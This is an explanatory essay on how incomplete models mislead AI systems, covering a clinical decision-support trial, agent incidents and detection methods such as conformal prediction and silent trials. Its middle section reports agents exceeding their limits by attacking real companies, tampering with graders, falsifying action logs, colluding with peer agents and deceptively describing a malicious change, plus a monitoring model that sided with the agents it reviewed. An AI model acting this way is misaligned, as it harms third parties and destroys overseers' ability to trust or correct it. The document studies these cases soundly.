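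### A language model in Nairobi clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) tested whether an AI system improves care by comparing clinicians who had it with colleagues who didn't.

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. The clinicians make every decision, with advice from Penda's system, AI Consult. It sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points during a visit, then displays a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate ones, or a red pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

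Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the system. The study covered 20,589 visits with it and 18,990 without. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which group each visit belonged to, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The error rates below are for the main study period and are calculated from the relative reductions and numbers needed to treat in the paper.

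| Kind of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

This is good evidence that a language model can improve on unaided care. The clinicians also seem to have learned from it. The share of visits in which the system's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. However, about half the visits with AI Consult still had a treatment error.

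The raters worked from clinicians' notes and did not examine the patients. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes had a median length of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement may therefore be in record-keeping rather than care, especially for history-taking, which improved the most. Raters also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. The median visit was also longer with the system, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

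The effect on patients is much less certain. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. A trial would need roughly 24,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small, and this one had fewer than 8,000. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%).

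Staff filed twelve safety reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the group without access, and each group had one death. In the group without access, a young adult with chest pain died after the system, running silently in the background, produced several red alerts. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after red alerts recommended giving oxygen. This was early in the study, when the alerts didn't always display properly, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

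In three other cases in the AI group, the system failed to suggest a safer alternative. One clinician misdiagnosed a child with a peptic ulcer, one prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and one missed a positive test for a stomach infection. Baydili and colleagues warn that fluent AI output can omit critical alternatives. In the last three reports, the notes lacked enough detail or the patient left before care was complete. A newer model might have helped in the first three cases, but not in the last three.

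Korom and colleagues found no case in which the system's advice caused harm. This is reassuring about common harms but not about rare ones. If the advice seriously harmed one patient in 7,000, a sample of 20,589 visits would still have about a 5% chance of including no such case. At that rate, the advice would seriously harm about 57 patients a year across the 400,000 visits that Penda handles.

### Do clinicians catch wrong advice?

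Developers often present a clinician's final say as the safeguard against a system's mistakes. This works only if clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice, and the Penda study provides much more evidence about whether they follow good advice than about whether they reject bad advice.

At first, clinicians often didn't respond to the warnings. In the opening weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in the AI group ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the group that couldn't see the alerts. Penda then fixed technical problems, coached its staff, and told clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The AI group's rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at 40%. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13% afterwards.

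Encouraging clinicians to clear alerts is risky if some of the alerts are wrong. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. The raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment and considered the treatment acceptable in the other 32%. By the end of the study, the most compliant tenth of clinicians left no red alerts unresolved, and some of them may have changed a sound treatment to clear one.

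A green tick could mislead in the opposite direction, because a clinician who read it as confirmation would have had less reason to look again. The raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits that ended with a green tick for treatment. The colour gave clinicians almost no information about errors in the choice of tests, since the error rate was 29% after red and 31% after green.

The study's averages can't show whether the clinicians became worse at spotting mistakes that the system missed. In the invented example below, doctors treat 1,000 patients, and the AI's advice is right for 900 of them.

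| | Right decisions, doctors alone | Right decisions, doctors with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right (900 patients) | 675 | 855 |
| AI wrong (100 patients) | 75 | 30 |
| All | 750 | 885 |

A trial would correctly report a large benefit. But the doctors make 45 fewer right decisions for the 100 patients about whom the AI is wrong, because they trust its advice over their own judgement. If the AI is wrong about these patients because they share something its model leaves out, as the patients with asthma did in the pneumonia data, the harm falls on the same kind of patient every time. To measure this harm, researchers would have to give clinicians deliberately wrong advice on test cases and compare them with unaided colleagues on the same cases.

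A system's design also limits what a clinician can catch. The cost algorithm prompted doctors to review only patients who scored between the 55th and 96th percentiles, so they got no prompt to reconsider a very ill patient with a lower score. The first sepsis model produced too many alerts, and staff who find sepsis in only one of every eight flagged patients may stop taking the alerts seriously.

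### What hospitals and clinicians report

Hospitals could find many of these problems by testing a model on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without this testing, citing a 2025 survey of American hospitals by Nong and colleagues. Many hospitals have been slow to replace the first sepsis model. Epic reported that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

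Local testing matters even for the better version. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that each organisation chooses its own alert threshold. At the four health systems in the 2026 comparison, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

Clinicians' opinions are a weak substitute for such tests. In Penda's survey, every respondent who used AI Consult said it had improved the quality of their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. Only 36 of the 57 clinicians replied, and those who disliked the system may have been less likely to reply. The responses are consistent with the fall in errors, but they can't reveal mistakes that both the clinicians and the system missed.

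When a hospital reports that it has tested a model, readers also can't tell what it tested. A hospital that checked the first sepsis model could have got an AUC of 0.87 or 0.53, depending on which scores it included. A check for racial bias could be misleading in the same way. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that the Black patients' recorded costs were similar to those of healthier white patients. A hospital that compared predicted costs with actual costs for each group would probably have concluded that the algorithm was fair.

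## Incidents in which AI agents misjudged their situation

A clinician can reject bad advice from an AI system, but an AI agent that works through software often carries out its own decisions. A false belief about what is on a computer, or who owns it, can therefore do damage before anyone notices. An agent's "belief" here means whatever its written reasoning and actions treat as true. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe agents that lost a user's files or broke into real companies because they misread their surroundings. The agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 also had a false belief, but correcting it would not have made them behave well.

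### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on the user's computer. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) retells his account. Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and suggested creating a new folder and moving the files there.

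The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. According to Gupta's analysis, Windows renames a file when a user tries to move it to a folder that doesn't exist. Suppose the agent is moving files A, B and C to a folder called "new". Moving A renames it "new". Moving B gives it the same name and overwrites A, and moving C then overwrites B. An agent that assumes the folder exists sees three successful moves, but only C is left.

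When Gupta couldn't find the folder, he asked the agent to undo its changes, and it tried to recover the files from a folder that had never existed. In its apology, quoted in a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage, the agent correctly guessed that the command to create the folder had failed, but it told Gupta that his files were in "an unknown location". By his analysis, the agent had overwritten them.

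The agent probably knew enough about Windows to avoid this. It lacked one fact about this particular computer, which it could have learned by listing the folders before moving anything. Gupta blames the lack of such a check. More general knowledge would have helped only if it had prompted the agent to look.

The evidence for this incident is thinner than the number of records suggests, because the records below all trace back to one user for their accounts of the lost files. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* lists a single press report, from WinBuzzer. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* relays a Mashable article about Gupta's own post. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), a summary labeled "AI generated", combines the lost files with a separate security flaw that could expose users' data.

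### Real companies mistaken for test targets

The following year, a similar mistake affected people who had never used the agent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of how well the company's Claude models could break into computers. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information, called a flag, on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where it could look.

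In fact the machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. Three models broke into the systems of three real organisations while looking for the flag. They differed in how they responded to signs that the targets were real:

| Model | Evidence that the target was real | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
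| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | In every run, it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real | It continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It had to register with outside services, and unfamiliar computers then ran its software | It suspected that the internet was real, then talked itself out of the idea |
| Internal research model (one run) | The system it had entered belonged to an account unrelated to the test | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

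The models' initial mistake was understandable. Designers of these tests often include realistic companies, so finding one is weak evidence that a model has left the simulation. In the Opus 4.7 test, the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

Mythos 5 had much better evidence that its environment was real when it published a harmful software package on a public registry. The registry required an account, which required an email address, and Mythos 5 tried several ways of paying for a phone number before it found an email provider that didn't require one. Early on, it noted in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation after all, because it didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and because the computers'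 clocks showed the year 2026.

A real computer's clock in 2026 would show that date. Anthropic doesn't explain why the date looked staged to the model, but a likely reason is that the model was trained on text written before 2026. If so, a gap in its training data led it to draw a false conclusion from ordinary evidence.

Mythos 5 never reconsidered its assumption that it was in a simulation. When automated security scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise. The learner in the coin example made a similar mistake by comparing two wrong hypotheses only with each other. A model that considers only explanations involving a simulation can fit almost anything into one of them. In reality, 15 systems ran the package during the time it was available, about an hour, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's systems.

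Even a well-founded belief in the simulation would not have justified the attack. Suppose that completing the test is worth 1 unit, that attacking a real company costs 1,000 units, and that the agent assigns a probability p to the company being real. Going ahead is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 1,000

which requires p to be below about 0.1%. An agent that is 99% sure it is in a simulation would lose about 9 units on average by attacking, so it should stop or ask. Anthropic similarly considers the lengths to which Mythos 5 went to be less than ideal, whatever the model believed. However, an agent that stopped whenever a test looked real could never complete a realistic test. Anthropic thinks that a prompt stating clearly which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether.

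The Opus 4.7 runs are harder to explain as the result of a false belief. Anthropic's general analysis attributes the model's persistence to an assumption that the real systems were part of the challenge, but Anthropic describes this reasoning in only two of the four runs in its detailed account. In the other two, the model may have known enough to stop and continued anyway, like the agents in earlier experiments that recognised risks when asked about them but took them during a task.

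Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic says the connection was already open, so there was nothing to break out of. If so, the first remedy is for people to check that a test environment is isolated before they use it.

Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, were involved. This rate may understate how often a model that reaches a real company mistakes it for a test target, because most of the runs may never have reached one. The account doesn't give the number that did, so the models could have attacked in 60% of those runs (if there were ten) or 0.6% (if there were a thousand). Other developers may also have had incidents that nobody noticed, since neither of the two affected organisations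 that Anthropic had managed to contact had detected the intrusion.

Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that it needs more tests to be confident. The evidence for improvement is weak because each model faced a different scenario. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, also judged its surroundings more accurately than Mythos 5 did, though it didn't act on that judgement.

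### Agents that set out to fool the scorer

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a flag. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

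Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in about 30% to 40% of its tasks, nobody can obtain the flag through the specified flaw. Within hours, the agents found a way to work out any flag without using the flaw. But they had read the benchmark's research paper, which led them to believe that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly.

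OpenAI hadn't set up the check the agents imagined, so they could have had perfect scores by submitting the flags. Instead they spent days trying to defeat it. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, tamper with the grading and falsify the records of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it.

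The false belief therefore helped cause the attack, because an agent that knew how OpenAI scored the tasks would have had much less reason to break into Hugging Face. It would probably still have cheated by submitting a flag it hadn't earned, even though it had been told to use only the specified flaw. METR also found that the agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which suggests they were not aiming only for a good score. METR reports that the agents were generally inclined to help "peers". One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Some agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Training an agent not to cheat might not change this willingness to join in.

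### Separating false beliefs, wrong aims and convenient beliefs

One way to distinguish a false belief from a wrong aim is to run the agent again with the missing fact. Investigators would compare

P(harm | fact withheld) with P(harm | fact supplied)

in otherwise identical situations. If the harm nearly disappears, the false belief was probably responsible. If the agent goes on to do something harmful anyway, its aim is at fault too. The comparison has to count every kind of harm, because the Hugging Face agents might stop attacking companies and still cheat on their tasks.

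The Gemini agent would presumably have passed this test, because it would have had no reason to start moving files if it had known the folder was missing. The internal Claude model went through something like the test by accident, since it stopped after finding evidence that its target was real.

Convenient beliefs are harder to identify. An agent holds them partly because they permit what it is already trying to do. Mythos 5 may have held such a belief, because deciding that the internet was simulated allowed it to finish its task. But Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation, so the belief could also have been an honest mistake that came from bad reasoning.

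Investigators could test this by, for example, showing the model identical signs of a real network in two settings. In the first, it can continue its task only if the network is simulated. In the second, it only has to say whether another agent's network is real. If it answered "simulated" 90% of the time in the first setting and 30% in the second, its task would be distorting its judgement.

These causes call for different remedies. Accurate instructions and a check before acting can correct a false belief, but fixing a wrong aim requires developers to change what training rewards. If the belief is convenient, the agent may explain away any new evidence, so someone with no stake in the task has to make the judgement. Developers could also require the agent to stop at certain signs, such as an account unrelated to the test, however it interprets them. Limits on an agent's permissions can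 help in all these cases because they apply whatever its reasons for acting.

Investigators can run such tests only if they can still use the model. METR couldn't query the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review by METR that would include access to the models. With that access, reviewers could repeat the runs using a prompt that correctly described the internet connection.

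### Relying on the agents' stated reasons

Without such experiments, the main evidence about what an agent believed is the reasoning it wrote before acting. That text may leave out the real cause of an action or give a reason that didn't affect it. An explanation written afterwards is even weaker evidence. For example, the Gemini agent's apology was a guess based on the commands in its session, and part of it was apparently wrong.

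There is some reason to trust the agents' recorded reasoning in the Hugging Face case. METR found that the agents tried hard to falsify records of their actions but didn't seem interested in altering the record of their reasoning. They also wrote openly about cheating, which they would probably have left out if they had been writing their reasoning to look good.

The investigators could read only a small part of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves, because many were millions of tokens long and they had six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise the rest. These copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, a copy failed to make clear that an agent had deceptively described a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository. A second copy suggested that the first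 had been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. METR warns that its picture of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable as a result.

The developers also influence what outsiders learn. Anthropic wrote the account of its own incidents and describes them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The evidence it reports mostly supports that description, apart from the Opus 4.7 runs, but the company has an obvious interest in describing them that way. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But it acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editorial decisions.

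According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. That could show whether developers had rewarded agents for passing tests by any available means. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded this question.

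## Methods for detecting an incomplete model

Investigators worked out what the agents had believed only after the damage was done, but developers want to find gaps in a system's model before anyone relies on it. They can look for signs of uncertainty, compare new cases with old ones, run experiments, or observe the system in use in a hospital. Most of these methods do not reveal a variable that nobody recorded.

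### Disagreement among models

Developers often train several models separately and treat disagreement within this ensemble as a sign of missing knowledge. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) illustrates the advantage over a single model with five networks that label points on a line as 0 or 1. Where both labels were common, the networks gave uncertain predictions. In the middle of the line, their predictions conflicted and any one network's prediction could be confident or uncertain, so someone with only one network might have trusted a confident answer there.

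But an ensemble gives no warning if its members share the same error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that replace slow engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never directly compares a new input with the training inputs, so it can fail to flag an unfamiliar one. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that graph neural networks, which process data about connected items, made nearly the same predictions despite having different starting points, even under distribution shift, where their errors grew.

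Jiménez and colleagues add that common methods capture only part of the variation they should. Training models from different starting points shows how much the training procedure affects the answer, but not how much a different sample of patients would. Developers can address this by giving each model its own random sample of the records, but that doesn't help detect an unrecorded cause. In the drug example from the first section, the records omitted severity, and the drug appeared to add 14.5 percentage points to the risk of death. If a thousand models were each trained on a random resample of those records, their estimates would typically differ from 14.5 by about 1.8 points, and almost certainly all thousand would estimate that the drug raises the risk of death.

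*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the models in an ensemble can agree perfectly while an important fact is unknown. In a medical version of the paper's example, a hospital has given a drug only to adults. In children the drug either always works or always fails, with equal odds, and the adult results give no evidence about which. The best prediction for any child is a 50% chance of success. If every model learns to give that answer, the models agree, and the usual calculation attributes all the uncertainty to chance. Yet treating one child would show whether the drug works in children, which no number of adult records could do.

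Young also analyses networks that fit a fixed dataset exactly. How much these networks disagree with each other depends on their random starting values and on a setting the developer chose, so their disagreement can be much larger or smaller than the true uncertainty.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Machcha and colleagues used to turn a model's probabilities into sets of plausible answers, also works for numbers. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay. It runs the model on 999 past patients who weren't in the training data, and records the size of each error in days. For 90% coverage, it sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

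⌈0.9 × (999 + 1)⌉ = 900

where the brackets mean "round up". If the 900th smallest error is 3 days, every new prediction gets a range of 3 days either side. A patient with a predicted stay of 7 days gets a range of 4 to 10.

The method guarantees that the range for a new patient has at least a 90% chance of containing her actual stay. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the short proof. When the new patient's error is ranked by size with the other 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the range contains her stay. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but a bad model makes bigger errors and so gets wider ranges, from which the hospital can tell not to rely on it.

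The proof assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines cases as exchangeable if every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. If the hospital starts to admit sicker patients, the assumption fails, and many more than 10% of stays may fall outside their ranges.

Acting on a model can also break the assumption. In the drug example, conformal prediction could give valid ranges for patients as long as doctors kept prescribing as before. The guarantee would no longer hold once the hospital withdrew the drug, because the untreated patients would then include most of the severe cases.

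Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to average coverage. Suppose one patient in twenty has a rare disease, and the ranges are right for only 52% of these patients but 92% of the others. The overall coverage is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%, which is the guaranteed level. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this problem and shows that some stronger guarantees are impossible without further assumptions.

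A hospital can calibrate the ranges separately for each group, and *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) proposes a method that also works for overlapping groups. But small groups provide little data. With eight past patients, the rule requires the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the range has to be infinitely wide. Such a range always contains the true value but doesn't help a doctor. Someone also has to specify the groups, which is impossible if the records don't show who has the disease.

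### Detecting unfamiliar patients

Another approach is to check whether a new patient resembles those in the training data. One kind of score measures distance. Suppose two blood tests usually rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. If a patient's results are a and b standard deviations above average, a common score is

d = √( (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²) )

A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both tests scores about 1.5. One who is 1.5 above on one test and 1.5 below on the other scores 6.7, although neither result is unusual by itself. The system could refer the second patient to a doctor.

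Other scores use likelihood. Developers train a model to estimate how probable each record is, and flag the improbable ones. This can fail when a record has many entries. Suppose each of 100 independent test results is normal for 90% of patients. The most probable single record has 100 normal results, so it gets the best possible score. But a typical patient has about ten abnormal results, and fewer than one in 37,000 has none. Such a record may come from a form on which someone left every box at its default.

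Unfamiliar patients aren't always at risk of a bad decision. A 104-year-old with a sprained wrist would get a high distance score, though her treatment may be obvious. If a detector flags too many patients like her, staff may start to ignore it.

More seriously, any such score depends only on what is in the record. Two patients with the same record get the same score, even if one is dying of an unrecorded condition. The same applies to whole hospitals. In the drug example, a second hospital gave the drug mainly to mild cases. Both hospitals treated 1,000 of their 2,000 patients, so if severity isn't recorded, their patients look identical. A detector would give no warning, even though the model predicts that 13% of untreated patients at the second hospital will die and 37% do.

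### Experiments and negative controls

Researchers can also test whether a model represents the right causes and effects. The inductive bias probe did something similar for Othello, but it needs a known board. For a patient, the most direct test is to change the treatment and see what happens. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a claim about an action nobody took needs causal assumptions or, where possible, an experiment.

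A small experiment can catch a large error. Suppose the hospital gives the drug to 100 patients chosen at random and withholds it from another 100. On average, 17.5% of the first group and 25% of the second will die. With that result, the 95% interval for the drug's effect runs from about 19 fewer deaths per 100 patients to about 4 more. This is too uncertain to prove that the drug works, but it rules out the model's estimate that the drug causes 14.5 more deaths per 100.

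Like larger trials, this one could miss rare harms. Doctors may also refuse to withhold a drug they trust from very ill patients, which would leave those patients out of the trial.

When an experiment isn't possible, researchers can use a negative control, an outcome that the treatment can't have affected. Suppose 40% of the treated patients had been in hospital during the year before their first dose, compared with 20% of the untreated patients. The drug can't have caused those earlier stays, so the two groups must already have differed. That is a reason to distrust a simple comparison of their death rates.

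A negative control can't reveal a hidden cause that doesn't affect it. For example, if severe cases of the disease come on within days, the treated patients may have been as healthy as the others a year earlier. Choosing a control also takes medical knowledge, since the records don't show which outcomes a drug can't affect.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis takes for granted that something may be missing and asks how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. VanderWeele and Ding, in *Sensitivity analysis in observational research*, introduced a widely used measure called the E-value. It considers an unrecorded cause with links to both the treatment and the outcome. If g₁ and g₂ are the strengths of those links, expressed as ratios, the cause can inflate the apparent risk ratio by a factor of at most

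g₁g₂ / (g₁ + g₂ − 1)

The E-value is the strength that would just be enough to explain away an observed risk ratio, RR, if both links were equally strong. Setting g²/(2g − 1) equal to RR gives the formula in *Conducting sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*:

E-value = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) )

In the drug example, 27.5% of treated patients and 13% of untreated patients died, so RR is about 2.12 and the E-value is about 3.7. Severity exceeds this because severe disease is nine times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and it makes death four times as likely without the drug and six times as likely with it.

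Severity is strong enough to reverse the conclusion, not just explain it away. An analyst who guessed strengths of 9 and 6 would get a factor of 54/14, or about 3.9. Dividing 2.12 by this gives 0.55, so the drug might cut deaths by as much as 45% (the true reduction is 30%).

CRAN's *Examples from Sensitivity Analysis without Assumptions*, a guide to a statistics package, describes a study of infant deaths from respiratory infection. The risk of death was 3.9 times as high among babies fed only formula, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 8.7, but the researchers hadn't recorded smoking. According to the sensitivity analysis, smoking would need risk ratios of about 7.3 with both formula feeding and death to explain away the estimate, which seems implausible. Risk ratios of 3.0 would be enough to extend the interval to "no effect", which is easier to imagine.

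The E-value doesn't show whether a hidden cause exists. The drug's E-value would still be 3.7 if doctors had prescribed the drug by tossing a coin. An analyst who has only the records can't judge whether a cause that strong is plausible, but a doctor who knows that colleagues save the drug for the sickest patients will find it very plausible.

### Silent trials

A model that passes tests on old records can still fail on new patients. In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on current patients but doesn't let the results affect their care. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial at a children's heart service. The model predicted the length of stay at each of 1,052 admissions. The researchers hid the predictions from clinicians and later compared them with the actual stays.

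*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of a language-model system. The system reads clinical notes to find six side effects of a type of cancer immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the heart or lungs. The researchers measured its performance by the F₁ score, which combines the share of real cases the system finds with the share of its positive results that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

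On 263 old notes, the system scored 0.92 for current side effects and 0.91 for past ones. The researchers then ran it silently on 884 new notes from May to July 2025, and the scores fell to 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. They attributed the drop to changes in the patients and how staff wrote notes.

Some of the drop may have other causes. The later scores also cover judgements about severity, cause and certainty, so the comparison isn't exact. The researchers also reported the best of several combinations of model and design that they had tried on the 263 notes, so its score on those notes was probably a little too high (the optimiser's curse). Either way, a hospital that relied on the first figures would have expected too much.

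In a silent trial nobody acts on the model's output, so the trial can't show what happens when people do. The two-number drug model would pass a silent trial at its own hospital, because doctors there would go on prescribing as before. The hospital could then withdraw the drug with more confidence than it had before the trial.

The outcome researchers choose can also hide gaps. *The silent trial* describes a model for hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, and counts patients as having the condition the model looks for if they had surgery. Its researchers acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's wishes. As with unrecognised sepsis, a model that misses the same patients as the staff will appear to be right.

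Researchers also run and report silent trials in widely different ways. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 survey that found no formal guidance on silent trials.

### Monitoring for drift

Conditions keep changing after a trial ends. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. In a 13-month silent test on 5,882 appointments, its AUC was 0.61, compared with 0.65 on earlier data. The most informative variable had been the reason for the appointment, and the model had apparently learned something from cases where that field was blank. Staff left it blank for 13% to 15% of appointments from 2015 to 2019, but for only 5% or 6% by the time the hospital began to act on the predictions.

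A hospital can catch changes like this by regularly comparing each column of its data with the training data. That wouldn't work at the second hospital in the drug example, where the recorded columns look the same, but the outcomes would quickly reveal the problem. The model predicts 13 deaths among the first 100 untreated patients, with a standard deviation of about 3.4, but about 37 would die.

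Monitoring outcomes is much slower when they take years to appear. The results are also harder to interpret once doctors act on the predictions, because preventing a predicted harm makes the model look less accurate. One solution is to keep hiding the predictions from doctors for a small random group of patients, but that is hard to justify if the model helps.

The review also found little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice.

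### Legal duties to test

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will require developers of high-risk AI systems to test them before sale, check their training data for gaps and bias, and monitor the systems in use. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national arrangements weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the later date covers medical devices. A product already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

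The duties may also be reduced. The European Commission can limit specific requirements where device law already gives equal protection, and it must set out the details by 2 August 2027, under a provision reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A separate Commission proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Until the new duties apply, AI medical devices must still meet existing device law, which requires clinical evidence before sale and surveillance afterwards.

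A duty to look for gaps is useful because many hospitals adopt models without testing them locally, but a developer can report only the gaps it recognises. The maker of the drug model could test it thoroughly on held-out records and document excellent calibration without mentioning severity.

### What data alone can reveal

Young divides uncertainty into chance, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only a different source of data would remove. This division explains most of the pattern in how the methods fail:

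| Gap in the model | Can the existing kind of data reveal it? | What would fill it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few patients of a recorded type | Yes | More patients of that type |
| New patients who differ in recorded ways | Yes | Outcomes for those patients |
| A changed link between records and outcomes | Yes, once outcomes arrive | New data and an explanation |
| An unrecorded cause of both treatment and outcome | Sometimes a hint, from a negative control | A new measurement or a randomised trial |
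| Cases that staff never recognised | No | Independent tests on a sample of patients |
| The effect of an untried treatment | No | An experiment or well-established theory |

A small amount of data can be enough if it comes from the right source. Suppose that in Young's example each treated child points to the right answer only 90% of the time. His bound implies that data from ten children would remove at least 98% of the removable uncertainty on average, while data from any number of adults would remove none.

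Outside knowledge matters here because someone first has to suspect that children might differ. That knowledge could come from a language model trained on the medical literature, but probably not from a second model trained on the same hospital records. Wang and colleagues note that a model is useful for evaluating another system only if it is sufficiently independent of that system.

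## Methods for limiting the harm

A hospital can test a model carefully and still miss a variable that nobody recorded, so developers also look for ways to limit the harm a system does when its model is wrong. Some methods change how the system chooses actions, while others restrict what it can do or learn. Nearly all work better if someone suspects where the model is incomplete.

### Penalising uncertain actions

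A system that learns only from records can't try an action to see what happens, so it has good reason to be pessimistic about actions that the records barely cover. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a simulator on a fixed set of data and then search it for the policy with the highest penalised reward:

penalised reward = r − λu

Here r is the predicted reward of an action, u is the estimated error of the simulator for that action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

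Suppose λ is 1 and the system is comparing two drugs. Drug A has a predicted benefit of 10 with an uncertainty of 6, and drug B has a predicted benefit of 7 with an uncertainty of 1. An ordinary planner picks A, but a pessimistic one subtracts the uncertainty and picks B, by 6 to 4. The same penalty could rule out the enormous dose that looked best in the learned simulator. But if the system wrongly puts A's uncertainty at 0.5, the pessimistic planner picks A, by 9.5 to 6.

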